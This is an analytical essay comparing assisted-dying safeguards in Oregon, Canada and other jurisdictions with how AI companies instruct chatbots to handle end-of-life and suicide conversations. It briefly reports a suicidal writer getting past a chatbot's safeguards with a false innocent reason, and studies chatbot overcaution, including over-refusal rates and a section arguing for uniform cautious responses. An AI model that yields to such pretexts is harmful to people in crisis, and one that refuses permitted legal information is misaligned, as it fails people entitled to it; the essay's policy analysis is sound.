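# What assisted-dying safeguards teach about AI responses to end-of-life conversations

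## Assisted-dying laws and their safeguards

Assisted dying is lawful help to end one's life, whether the person takes a prescribed substance or a clinician gives it. Oregon passed its law in the 1990s. Canada, the Netherlands, Belgium, Switzerland, all six Australian states and a growing number of US states now allow some form of assisted dying. People in those places talk to AI chatbots about their health, and some will ask about dying. One might be a 76-year-old woman in Portland, Oregon, who has pancreatic cancer and is in hospice care. Her doctor thinks she has about four months to live. She might type, "I want to use the Death with Dignity law. How do I ask for it, and how long does it take?"

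She is invented but typical of the people who use that law. The Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary* (2026) covers 400 people who died under the law in 2025. Their median age was 76, 61% had cancer and 92% were in hospice care. Doctors most often reported that these patients feared losing their autonomy and the activities that made life enjoyable (89% each). They reported pain, or worry about pain, for 37%.

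Her question has a factual answer, most of which is in a public statute. But she has also told a chatbot that she wants to end her life, and the chatbot can't see her medical chart. It can't verify whether she is 76 or 16, whether any doctor has diagnosed cancer, or whether a relative is typing for her. It could give her a helpline number and little else, a response known as a crisis redirect, but that fails her if her story is true. Or it could accept her account and explain the procedure, which might be the wrong answer for someone who tells the same story during a suicidal crisis (a state in which a person is at near-term risk of attempting suicide).

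Legislators who allowed assisted dying also had to work out how people who barely know a patient can tell whether they should act on her request. They answered with safeguards, which are legal conditions and procedures meant to prevent assisted deaths that should not happen. Some have been in force for almost thirty years and have left a public record. Very little has been written comparing them with AI policies, so the comparison has to start from the laws themselves.

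The safeguards control access to the means of dying and mostly don't restrict conversation about it. *Oregon's Death with Dignity Act*, as published by the Oregon Health Authority, lets a hospital forbid its doctors to take part and punish those who do, but giving a patient information about the law on request does not count as taking part. Under the same statute, acts done in accordance with it are not legally suicide or assisted suicide. Neither clause was written with software in mind, but a chatbot that explained the procedure to the woman in Portland would be doing something her doctor can do before any safeguard applies.

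### An Oregon request, step by step

Broadly, five things can go wrong with a request. The patient may be unable to make the decision, someone may be pressuring her, the diagnosis or prognosis may be wrong, the wish may pass, or someone may hide what happened. Oregon's statute lists its steps under the heading "Safeguards" without giving reasons for them, so matching each step to a danger takes a little inference.

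The process starts when the woman makes an oral request to her attending physician, the doctor primarily responsible for treating her terminal disease. The doctor records the request and makes an initial judgment about whether she has an incurable disease that will probably kill her within six months, whether she can make and communicate health care decisions, and whether she is asking voluntarily. The doctor must also explain her diagnosis and prognosis, the risks and probable result of the medication, and the alternatives, including hospice care and pain control. A patient who is asking because she wrongly believes her pain is untreatable should learn otherwise from this explanation.

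Next, a consulting physician examines her and her records, and must confirm the terminal diagnosis in writing and check again that she is capable, informed and acting voluntarily. This step guards mainly against misdiagnosis, and the six-month prognosis is its least reliable part. During a House of Commons debate on a similar rule in September 2026, the surgeon and MP Zubir Ahmed said of such predictions, "I am as often wrong as I am right", as Pylas (2026) reported in *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying in England and Wales*. In Oregon, only 24 (6%) of the 400 people who died under the law in 2025 had lived more than six months after getting their prescription. But 6% is the minimum error rate, and the real one could be a good deal higher, because a patient who takes the medication after three weeks has no chance to outlive a six-month prognosis.

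If either doctor suspects that depression or another disorder is impairing the patient's judgment, the doctor must refer the patient to a psychiatrist or psychologist, and nobody may prescribe until that specialist clears the patient. This is the main safeguard against prescribing to someone who lacks the capacity to decide. Doctors rarely use it, and the state's 2025 summary records two such referrals. That count covers only patients who qualified, because doctors report to the state when they write a prescription, so it omits anyone the specialist turned away.

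The patient also has to sign a written request in front of two witnesses, who attest that she seems capable and that nobody is coercing her. At least one witness must not be a relative, stand to inherit, or work at the facility treating her. Her attending physician can't be a witness. Pressuring someone into a request is a serious felony. The doctor must recommend that she tell her next of kin, but can't refuse her request because she declines to, which makes sense if the pressure might come from her family. In 2025, 94% of patients told their families.

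Oregon's law also requires waiting periods to protect against impulsive decisions. A patient must repeat her oral request at least 15 days after the first one, and at least 48 hours must pass between her written request and the prescription. When she makes the second oral request, the doctor must offer her the chance to withdraw. The law requires her to be capable when she makes a request, but she can withdraw at any time and in any manner, even if she is no longer capable.

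Since 2020, doctors have been able to skip the waiting period for patients who would probably die before it ended. They did so for 193 people in 2025, or 30% of those who received prescriptions. The median time from first request to death was 24 days in 2025, compared with 39 days for the years up to 2023.

Immediately before writing the prescription, the attending physician checks again that the patient's decision is informed. After that, nobody has to check whether she is still capable and free of pressure, even on the day she takes the medication. She can take it the same week, keep it for months or never use it. Of the 637 people who got prescriptions in 2025, 358 had taken the medication by late January 2026, 100 had died of other causes without taking it, and the state did not yet know what the other 179 had done. A doctor does not have to be present when a patient takes the medication,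 and in 21% of the 2025 deaths with information on who was present, neither a health care provider nor a volunteer was there.

The last safeguard is reporting, which makes concealment harder. Both doctors complete compliance forms, and whoever dispenses the medication files a copy of the record with the state. Under the Oregon Health Authority's reporting rules, the attending physician must send another form within ten days of the patient taking the medication or dying of another cause. The authority reviews a sample of records each year, publishes statistics and reports breaches to the licensing boards. In 2025 it referred no physicians to the state medical board for failing to report properly.

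That clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. Tom Jeanne, then Oregon's deputy state health officer, told Irish legislators that the law provides no medical oversight separate from that of other medical care (Jeanne (2023), in *Opening statement*). A doctor who filled in every form but failed to notice that a son was coercing the patient would probably still pass review.

### Other designs

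The laws differ mainly on whether the person must be dying and who administers the substance. Oregon's law requires that patients be expected to die within six months and that they take the substance themselves. The other US laws follow Oregon's closely on both points.

The Australian states also require a terminal illness, with a limit of six or twelve months, and they also use two assessors. They allow a clinician to give the substance, but on varying terms. Vachon and Beauregard (2026), in *An International Comparison of Assisted Dying Regimes*, report that patients took the substance themselves in about 82.5% of Victoria's cases between 2019 and 2024, because Victoria made that the default and allowed the alternative only for people physically unable to do it. In Queensland, clinicians gave it in 73% of cases in 2024–25. (Both authors write for Cardus, a Canadian think tank that is critical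 of Canada's law. Where official sources cover the same ground as their comparison, the two agree.)

Canada has two procedures. Track 1 is for people whose natural death is "reasonably foreseeable", and Track 2, which Parliament added in 2021, is for people whose death is not. Health Canada's *Sixth Annual Report on Medical Assistance in Dying in Canada* (2025) sets out how they differ. Track 1 has no minimum period, and the median time from request to death in 2024 was 15 days. On Track 2, at least 90 clear days must separate the start of the first assessment from the death, and the median time from request to death was 118 days. One of the two Track 2 assessors must have expertise in the condition causing the suffering, or they must find a third who does. The assessors must also be satisfied that the person has seriously considered other ways of relieving the suffering, such as pain treatment,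 counselling or disability support.

Canada already has something like a context-sensitive policy. Assessors first decide what kind of case they have, and that decision determines how much protection the person gets. Much therefore depends on the first decision, but its criterion, whether death is "reasonably foreseeable", is vague. Vachon and Beauregard point out that the law sets no time frame for it, and that some clinicians have interpreted it to include deaths that might be ten years away.

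Canada's rules are stricter than Oregon's at the final step. A clinician gave the substance in every Canadian case in 2024, and the person normally has to consent again immediately beforehand. People on Track 1 who are at risk of losing capacity can waive that last consent in advance, and 785 people died under such a waiver that year. The waiver becomes invalid if the person shows refusal or resistance.

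The Netherlands and Belgium do not require that an adult be dying. The patient's suffering must be unbearable, with no prospect of relief, and the doctor has to agree that the patient meets this standard. Both countries also allow assisted dying for some minors, on extra conditions. In Canada, the patient decides whether the suffering is intolerable and needs only to have considered the alternatives, whereas a Dutch doctor must be convinced that no reasonable alternative is left. According to research that Vachon and Beauregard cite, Dutch doctors refuse requests mainly because a reasonable alternative remains, and most patients refused for this reason don't ask again after trying the treatment.

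Switzerland has no assisted-dying statute. Its criminal code punishes people who assist a suicide only if their motives are selfish, which has allowed private associations to offer assistance. The person must have decision-making capacity, get a doctor's prescription and perform the final act themselves. Most of the detailed rules come from the associations and from professional guidelines. The authorities investigate each death.

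| Law | Must the person be dying? | Who gives the substance | Second assessor | Waiting period | Minors | Check after death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | Yes, within 6 months | The patient | Yes | 15 days, with exemptions | Excluded | State collects reports, reviews a sample |
| Australian states | Yes, usually within 6 or 12 months | Either, on terms set by each state | Yes | Varies by state | Excluded | State oversight body |
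| Canada, Track 1 | Death "reasonably foreseeable" | Either; in practice a clinician | Yes | None | Excluded | Reports to Health Canada; no national case review |
| Canada, Track 2 | No | Either; in practice a clinician | Yes, with expertise in the condition | 90 days, with exemptions | Excluded | As for Track 1 |
| Netherlands | No | Either; in practice a clinician | Yes | None fixed | Some admitted | Regional committee reviews each reported case |
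| Belgium | No, for adults | Usually a clinician | Yes; a third doctor if death is not near | One month if death is not near | Some admitted | National commission reviews each reported case |
| Switzerland | No | The patient | None in statute | None in statute | No age in statute | Authorities investigate each death |

### How many people use these laws

Assisted deaths made up an estimated 1.0% of all deaths in Oregon in 2025. In Canada the share was 5.1% in 2024, or 16,499 people. Those were the newest Canadian figures in June 2026, according to Nicole Ireland's *Medical assistance in dying has been legal for 10 years in Canada* (2026). The Dutch review committees received 9,958 reports of assisted deaths in 2024, about 5.8% of all deaths in the country.

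Vachon and Beauregard suggest that permissive eligibility rules may help explain why assisted dying's share of deaths is five times higher in Canada than in Oregon. If they mean Track 2, it can't explain much of the gap. Track 2 accounted for 732 assisted deaths in 2024, 4.4% of the total, and without them Canada's share would still be about 4.9%. Unused prescriptions in Oregon don't explain most of the gap either. About a third of recipients since 1997 have no recorded death from the medication, but if everyone who got a prescription in 2025 had taken it, Oregon's share would have risen only to around 1.5%. Most of the gap must therefore come from differences in who asks and who qualifies. Canada's loose definition of a foreseeable death may contribute, and so may having a clinician give the substance, which some people might prefer to doing it alone, but these figures can't separate the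 two effects.

Canada also publishes the outcomes of requests that did not end in an assisted death, which Oregon's summary does not. Health Canada counted 22,535 requests in 2024. In 4,017 cases the person died of something else first, in 1,327 the assessors found the person ineligible, and in 692 the person withdrew. Track 2 produced 4.4% of the deaths but 24.2% of the findings of ineligibility. This is consistent with the extra scrutiny having some effect, but it could equally mean that a larger share of Track 2 applicants were never likely to qualify.

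Growth has slowed in both places. Canada's total rose by 6.9% in 2024, after rising by more than 30% a year up to 2022. In Oregon, prescriptions rose by about 5% in 2025. They had jumped by 29% in 2023, largely because the legislature stopped requiring patients to live in the state, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Death with Dignity Act prescriptions continued rise in 2025* (2026).

Advocates often quote these numbers, sometimes carelessly. *Canada's MAiD Regime Faces a Reckoning* (Vachon, 2026) attributes the 16,499 deaths to 2025 and calls assisted dying the country's sixth-leading cause of death. Those deaths occurred in 2024, and Health Canada advises against ranking assisted dying among causes of death, because death certificates record the underlying illness as the cause.

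### The law in late 2026

In the United States, 13 states and Washington, D.C. now allow assisted dying. The newest are Delaware, Illinois and New York, which joined in February 2026. This list comes from a guide by Compassion & Choices (2026), a group that campaigns for these laws. The guide gives the total as thirteen jurisdictions but lists fourteen, with a statute cited for each except Montana, where the authority is a state supreme court decision. Its summary of the laws' common requirements (an adult, a six-month prognosis, capacity, and a substance the patient takes) matches Oregon's statute. Some details differ between states. For example, New York and Hawaii require a mental health evaluation for every applicant, while Oregon requires one only if a doctor suspects a problem.

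In Britain, by contrast, recent bills to legalise assisted dying have failed. The Scottish Parliament rejected its bill by 69 votes to 57 on 17 March 2026 (CMS, *End of the road?*, 2026). The first bill for England and Wales passed the House of Commons in 2025 but ran out of time in the House of Lords, where members tabled over 1,200 amendments, according to the Institute for Government. The MP Lauren Edwards introduced a new version in June 2026, but the Commons defeated it at second reading (Bone, *Assisted dying bill defeated in House of Commons*, 2026). The vote, on 11 September, was 286 to 270. The bill would have required approval from two doctors and then an expert panel, one more layer than Oregon has. Opponents still called it unsafe, and Pylas lists coercion and the protection of disabled people among their concerns.

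Canada's law may soon change again. It excludes people whose only condition is a mental illness, but that exclusion is due to end in March 2027 after three delays, according to Global News' *After 10 years of MAID, key report on mental illness expansion nears* (2026). A parliamentary committee has since recommended postponing the change indefinitely. Alberta has passed a law that will end Track 2 in the province and require a prognosis of twelve months or less, though it had not taken effect when Vachon and Beauregard published their comparison in May.

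This makes the woman's question harder for a chatbot than it looks. If she lived in London, a chatbot could correctly tell her that no such procedure exists there. But a model relying on training data from 2025 could wrongly tell her the same thing if she lived in New York.

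## How AI companies tell their models to respond to talk of dying

If the woman in Portland typed her question into a chatbot, the company behind it would already have shaped the response through the model's training and written guidance, the classifiers that monitor the conversation, and product features such as helpline banners.

The model is the trained AI system that writes the replies. Its developer writes guidelines for how it should behave and trains it by rewarding replies that follow them. The developer may also add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that scans the conversation for signs of risk but doesn't reply to the user. When it detects such signs, the chatbot (the product people use to talk to the model) can display a helpline number or pass the conversation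 to a more cautious model.

These parts can conflict. A model might explain Oregon's procedure to the woman in full while a banner next to the reply urges her to call a crisis line.

*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) compares the public policies of six AI developers as of February 2026. It was written for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics, civil society groups and media organisations. Most of the developers offered crisis resources, but they differed in how much else the chatbot would do, from staying in the conversation and suggesting calming exercises to refusing everything except a hotline number. The comparison has no entry for terminal illness or assisted dying.

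### How many users talk about suicide

The companies wrote these policies with suicidal crises in mind, and the number of users who may be at risk helps explain why. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. That is 150,000 people for every hundred million weekly users, and OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users. The company published more safety results in May 2026 but did not update the estimate.

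Requests for assisted dying are much rarer. Canada had about 430 a week in 2024, equal to 0.001% of its roughly 41 million people. OpenAI's weekly share is more than a hundred times larger. The comparison is rough, since many people ask about assisted dying without ever applying, and one person might discuss it with a chatbot for weeks. Even so, a company that designs for the typical user who mentions wanting to die will probably design for someone in crisis.

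The two groups may also overlap in the data. OpenAI doesn't specify whether a terminally ill person asking about a lawful procedure would count towards the 0.15%. It does acknowledge that catching a useful share of the unsafe conversations means tolerating some false alarms, much as a screening test for a rare disease flags many healthy people. Such a system could easily flag the woman in Portland by mistake.

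### OpenAI's rules in 2025

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". The version of 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) gives each instruction a level of authority. Nobody outside OpenAI can override a "root" rule. Developers who build products on the model can change developer-level rules, and developers and users can change user-level ones.

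OpenAI's rule on self-harm is at root level. The model must not encourage or enable self-harm, should convey that people care and can help, and must advise getting immediate help if the user is in imminent danger. It should respond the same way if the user hasn't mentioned suicide but the context strongly suggests a credible risk. In one example, a user who has lost a job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy an ordinary hardware item. The approved reply expresses concern and suggests a mental health professional or a crisis line instead of answering the question.

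A user-level section on mental health more generally says the model should acknowledge the person's feelings, help them feel heard, offer resources where appropriate, and never change the subject or quit the conversation. For a user who admits to suicidal thoughts, OpenAI approves a reply that responds to what the person said and then lists helplines. It marks a reply as a violation if it opens with "I am not a therapist" and moves straight to a hotline. So by late 2025 OpenAI had rejected, at least in its written guidance, replies that only refer the user to a crisis line.

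Under a developer-level section, the model should answer legal and medical questions with information but not definitive professional advice, and should add a short disclaimer or suggest seeing a professional.

None of these sections mentions terminal illness or assisted dying, so we can only infer how they apply to the woman in Portland. If the model treats her question as a legal and medical one, it should explain the procedure and suggest that she talk to her doctor. Oregon's statute supports this reading, because acts that comply with it are not legally suicide. But if the model detects a credible risk of self-harm, the root rule takes priority over the others, and a cautious model could classify an explanation of how to make a request as something that "enables" self-harm.

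A hospice that built its own chatbot on the model would still have this problem. It could change the sections on mental health and professional advice, but it couldn't switch off the self-harm rule. At most, it could tell the model who the chatbot's users are and hope that the model interprets their questions differently.

### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. A dying person's question about a lawful procedure looks like one of those situations.

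OpenAI's new Model Spec has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. To minimize harm, the model must still respect firm safety boundaries and also consider the foreseeable consequences of its actions. A new subsection, "consider context carefully", covers how the model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what a user intends and prefers.

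Neither Newsroom America nor *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports any change to the rules on self-harm. Most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits where people need protection, and OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the rulebook (Constantin, 2026). It conceded the same about the 2025 version.

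In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two texts and judged them "philosophically and practically similar". Mowshowitz found that the levels of authority work much as before, but that OpenAI's explanation of the purpose of root rules now puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on privacy and legal violations. Mowshowitz thinks this is a change for the worse, but notes that most of the key elements appear in both versions.

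Mowshowitz quotes a new passage on paternalism that is more relevant to end-of-life questions. In it, OpenAI warns that a model undermines human agency when it privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model should consider how the user might react to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully, and it can raise these things. But it must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

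For the woman in Portland, this seems to favour explaining the law, mentioning that hospice care and pain control might help with whatever she fears most, and leaving the decision to her. It fits a suicidal crisis badly, because a person in crisis may feel very differently a week later, and a model that deferred to the stated wish could do irreversible harm. Presumably OpenAI relies on its firm safety boundaries in such cases. The passage's example, a user who might regret sending an angry email, offers little guidance for either person. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the revision's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model how to handle difficult cases.

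### Context as a reason for caution

OpenAI had already been training its models to use context in conversations about suicide. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes two changes. ChatGPT should connect an ordinary-looking request with signs of distress earlier in the same conversation. A model trained for safety reasoning also writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about warning signs in previous conversations. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

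OpenAI wants ChatGPT to keep responding helpfully in benign situations, so its policy is context-sensitive, meaning that the user's apparent situation can change the response. But every use of context that the company describes makes the model more careful. It gives no example in which learning something about a user, such as that she is in hospice care, makes the model more willing to answer. The post does not mention terminal illness or assisted dying.

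Suppose the woman had told ChatGPT, on the night of her diagnosis, that she couldn't see the point of going on. Three weeks later, calmer and better informed, she asks how to make a request under Oregon's law. A safety summary of the first conversation could make the model treat the second one as a warning sign. This might be right, since a doctor would want to know about that night too. But a doctor who suspected depression would refer her to a specialist, who could then clear her to go ahead. OpenAI describes no comparable way for a user to resolve the concern, apart from the time limit on the summaries.

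In internal tests on difficult cases, OpenAI found that safe responses increased by 50% in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm. Across separate conversations, they increased by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so readers can't tell from these figures how many unsafe responses remain. The safety summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score matters because users who don't know what a summary contains can't correct it.

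### Anthropic's protocol

Anthropic's broadest guidance for its model, Claude, is a document it calls a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the principles and rules of action in OpenAI's Spec, and thinks the October revision increased the difference.

Anthropic also publishes a separate protocol on suicide. The company trains Claude to respond to distress with empathy, refer people to trained helpers and encourage them to contact someone they trust. On Claude.ai, the consumer chatbot, a classifier checks for possible suicidal thoughts, fiction centred on suicide and users who want to help somebody else. When it finds any of these, a banner appears with crisis services for the user's region.

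Anthropic wrote in a December 2025 post that it trains Claude to reply appropriately by rewarding good answers. The company judges which answers are good partly from people's stated preferences and partly from its own thinking about Claude's character, with advice from in-house experts. The banner's listings come from ThroughLine, which maintains a network of helplines in more than 170 countries.

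A system broad enough to flag novelists would probably also flag the woman in Portland. That would do her fairly little harm, because the banner doesn't replace Claude's reply. But the banner would indicate little about her, because she would see the same one as a person in immediate danger.

Neither the protocol nor the December post mentions terminal illness or assisted dying. The protocol rules out using Claude for diagnosis, therapy or treatment recommendations, but a summary of Oregon's statute is none of those. Claude's reply would therefore depend on how it weighs a request for legal information against a possible sign of suicidal thinking.

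Much of what both companies ask for resembles safe messaging, a set of suicide-prevention conventions for talking about suicide, including leaving out details of methods, not presenting suicide as a solution or as inevitable, and pointing people to help. The convention on methods wouldn't stop a model from answering the woman's questions about how to make a request and how long it takes. The convention on solutions might, because any accurate account of Oregon's law presents a hastened death as one of her options, and a model that applied safe messaging strictly could rule out even that.

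### Google and the other developers

Google's policy for its Gemini chatbot, which covers self-harm under "dangerous activities", is closer to a uniform policy, one that gives every user who speaks of wanting to die the same kind of response. According to Saltz and Leibowicz's summary, when the system flags a prompt as having a high probability of involving self-harm or suicide, Gemini redirects the user to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. The policy is uniform only for the messages the system flags, so the woman would learn nothing about Oregon's law if her message crossed that threshold, but might get a full answer if it fell just below.

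The remaining companies had published less by February 2026. Meta offers a classifier that can detect content about suicide, but leaves developers to decide whether to block it. The policy of xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, prohibits promoting harm to a user's own life, though Saltz and Leibowicz note reports that Grok shares crisis resources inconsistently. They found no mention of the subject in the Chinese company DeepSeek's terms of use.

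Saltz and Leibowicz doubt that ending a conversation and displaying a phone number meets clinical standards for support. They cite research on adolescents with depression and anxiety, in which a "warm handoff" (a provider directly connecting the patient with the next one) worked significantly better than an electronic referral. To their knowledge, no company offered such a handoff to users at risk of suicide or self-harm. No company reported these users to the police either, and in August 2025 OpenAI gave privacy as its reason.

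A handoff would look different for the woman in Portland, because the people best placed to help her already visit her. A crisis counsellor could listen to her, but her attending physician and hospice team can take her request, treat her pain or notice that she is depressed. The most helpful response might be to suggest that she raise the question at their next visit. OpenAI's and Anthropic's general advice to involve professionals and trusted people allows for this suggestion, but neither company spells it out for people who are dying.

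### How well the models follow the rules

Anthropic published test results for several models in its December 2025 post. The table gives the share of responses it judged appropriate.

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Conversations of several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Taking over a real conversation from an older model | 36% | 73% | 91% |

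Anthropic ran these tests without Claude's system prompt, to see how the model behaves on its own. In the last test, Claude had to continue a conversation that an older model had sometimes handled badly, as though Claude had written the earlier replies. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 by February 2026. They still show that models almost always recognised an explicit danger in a single message but did much worse when the meaning emerged over several turns, as it would in many conversations about serious illness.

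Anthropic also checked for excessive caution and found that Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075% of harmless requests. Its example of a harmless request is about suicide prevention research, and its examples of ambiguous ones are fiction, research and indirect expressions of distress. Anthropic doesn't report trying a first-person request to die lawfully, which is a much harder test than a researcher's question, so the low refusal rate may not apply to the woman in Portland.

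OpenAI's results from October 2025 are similar. OpenAI reported that, on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, its automated grader scored the new version of GPT-5 at 91% compliance with the company's standards, up from 77% for the previous version. In separate tests, the score rose from 87.4% to 93.3% for users who expressed an intention to harm themselves, and from 80.5% to 89.0% for users who wanted instructions. OpenAI chose hard cases for these tests, so the error rate in ordinary use should be lower.

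All these scores depend on someone's judgment of what a good response is. OpenAI drew on more than 170 clinicians, some of whom wrote ideal answers and some of whom rated the models' replies. Clinicians rating responses on mental health, emotional reliance and suicide agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71–77% of the time.

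## The case for one cautious response to every wish to die

If clinicians can't agree on what a chatbot should write to someone who mentions suicide, a company might reasonably adopt a uniform policy instead of tailoring the reply. Nobody seems to have published a full defence of such a policy for end-of-life questions, so the case here draws on work on suicide prevention, AI companies' documents and criticism of assisted-dying laws.

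People who call a chatbot cautious often conflate three policies, any of which a company could adopt without the others. The chatbot can refuse to give information about suicide methods, add crisis resources such as a helpline number to whatever else it writes, or end the conversation and leave the user with the number.

The woman in Portland asked only about the procedure, so a chatbot could refuse to give method information and still answer her question. A helpline number might puzzle her, but she would still get her answer. She would go without it only if the chatbot ended the conversation.

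Even researchers who worry about chatbots tend to reject a general rule against answering anything that contains the word "suicide." Ateev Mehrotra of Brown University, who co-authored a study of chatbots' answers to questions about suicide, could imagine risk-averse lawyers telling a company to adopt such a rule. "And that's not what we want," he said in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Study warns AI chatbots may mishandle suicide-related questions*.

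### Uncertainty and unequal harms

A chatbot can usually rely only on what the user tells it. As Saltz and Leibowicz point out, minors can often misstate their age, and most AI systems have no access to a user's history of suicide attempts and self-harm, which is the best predictor of suicide. They also describe an essay by the writer Django Ellenhorn, who, while actively suicidal, got past a chatbot's safeguards by claiming an innocent reason for asking. If chatbots gave fuller answers to users with a terminal diagnosis, people in crisis could claim to have one.

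Better information would help less than one might hope, because every method of assessing risk predicts suicide poorly, according to Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*. It quotes Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years. A chatbot will therefore often guess wrong, and the company has to decide whether it would rather have more false alarms or more missed cases.

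The main argument for a uniform policy is that a chatbot can do more harm by mistaking a person in crisis for a patient with a legal question than by making the opposite mistake. The person in crisis could die, while the patient would probably be annoyed and could still ask her doctor.

A little algebra shows how far this goes. Suppose *p* is the probability that a user is in a suicidal crisis, *D* is the average harm of giving someone in crisis the fuller answer, and *c* is the average harm of giving anyone else the cautious one. Caution does less harm overall when

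*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

Suppose a permissive response to a suicidal person does a thousand times as much harm (*D*) as a cautious response to a dying patient (*c*). The cautious policy then does less harm overall whenever the share of people asking who are suicidal (*p*) is above about 0.1%. Even if 99 of every 100 people asking were dying patients, the cautious policy would do about a tenth as much harm as the permissive one.

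The thousand is invented, though, and the result depends heavily on it. *D* is an average over everyone in crisis, most of whom will survive whatever the chatbot writes, so it is much smaller than the harm of a death. *D* also depends on what the chatbot reveals. Someone could act on information about a method the same night, whereas using Oregon's law requires the approval of two doctors and, usually, a 15-day wait. The argument is therefore very strong for refusing method information and much weaker for refusing to explain a statute.

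### Scale and testing

A doctor's misjudgement affects one patient, but a flaw in a popular model recurs in every similar conversation until someone notices and fixes it. Kelly, Franz and colleagues, who reviewed studies of how chatbots respond when users disclose a risk of suicide or self-harm, think the quality of those responses could affect the rates of both across a whole population. This scale favours caution only if overly cautious responses do less harm than insufficiently cautious ones, since a badly designed helpline message would recur just as often.

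Scale also makes testing more valuable, and simple rules are easier to test. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists ease of testing, transparency and predictability among the benefits of clear rules, although the company generally prefers to cultivate judgment.

A company can check a million chatbot replies for a phone number much more easily than it can check whether they show an understanding of the user. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this. It reanalysed clinicians' ratings of chatbot replies from an earlier study, measuring agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The clinicians agreed most (0.82) on whether a reply named a specific resource, such as a helpline, and least (0.64) on whether it directly recognised the risk.

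But a rule that is easy to test can still produce bad replies. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's own example of a rule that can backfire is "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics". The company worries that Claude would learn to care more about following rules than about helping people.

### The argument from failed safeguards

Another argument for a single cautious response comes from critics of assisted-dying laws, although they weren't writing about chatbots. The laws depend on trained clinicians who meet the patient, and the critics think the safeguards fail anyway. If they are right, a chatbot that tried to separate dying patients from people in crisis would probably fail more often, because it would be attempting something similar with less information and no legal duty to intervene.

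*Carter v. Canada* opened the way to legalising assisted dying in Canada. According to *Ableism Entrenched*, an article on the country's training curriculum for assisted dying, the trial judge, Justice Lynn Smith, concluded that safeguards could greatly reduce the risks, but that their effectiveness would depend partly on physicians' "skills and commitment", as well as on monitoring and enforcement. A company that copies the safeguards into a chatbot's instructions would still lack the physicians they partly depend on.

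Scott Kim, a physician and bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, criticises Canada's assisted-dying law in *MAiD in Canada*, a special journal issue edited by Pullman and Flynn (2025). The law requires a serious and incurable condition, but official guidance defines "incurable" partly by the patient's own beliefs, values and goals. Kim argues that the patient's preferences therefore determine whether the patient meets the requirement, and calls the result an "autonomy only" system disguised as medicine. Kim asks whether safeguards and monitoring designed for a medical procedure are adequate for such a system.

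This criticism also applies quite well to AI. Suppose a company lets its model answer more fully when the user is terminally ill. If the only evidence is the user's own account, anyone willing to claim a terminal illness can meet the condition.

Kim also worries that a small number of clinicians provide a large share of assisted deaths. In Canada in 2023, 89 clinicians provided 35% of them, about 60 each, and Kim can't rule out that a small group with unusual views is shaping the practice. An AI model would concentrate judgment far more. If ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, OpenAI's 0.15% estimate comes to about 1.2 million people at possible risk each week, or about 60 every thirty seconds, all relying on the same model or a few versions of it.

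British clinicians have made a more practical version of the argument. Our Duty of Care is a group of over 5,300 health professionals who campaign against what they call assisted suicide, and the campaign organisation Care Not Killing funds it. *ODOC Briefing TIA Bill Post-Committee* (2025) criticises the first bill for England and Wales after a committee removed the requirement for a High Court judge to approve each case and rejected more than 80 amendments meant to strengthen the safeguards. The group accepts that the principles of the law on mental capacity are "clear and simple", but argues that they are hard to apply to people who are frail, distressed and possibly depressed. It also fears that assessors would miss coercion, especially in cases of domestic abuse.

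These criticisms don't measure how often safeguards fail. Kim mainly shows what Canada's rules permit, and acknowledges that the concentration of providers is hard to interpret without data on individual cases. Our Duty of Care opposed a bill that never became law, so its objections are predictions. The philosopher Wayne Sumner, writing in the same issue as Kim, considers such concerns about Canada misplaced or disingenuous. Pullman and Flynn report that they invited Sumner to the symposium behind the issue after he warned them it might look like an echo chamber. The other three keynote speakers all had known reservations about Canada's system.

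The argument also has a gap where it moves from clinics to chatbots. An assessor's mistake can lead to a patient receiving a lethal substance, but if a chatbot mistakenly explains the law to someone in crisis, assessors must still approve that person's request before the substance is provided. This is reassuring only to the extent that one trusts the assessors, so the argument should worry critics of assisted dying more than its supporters.

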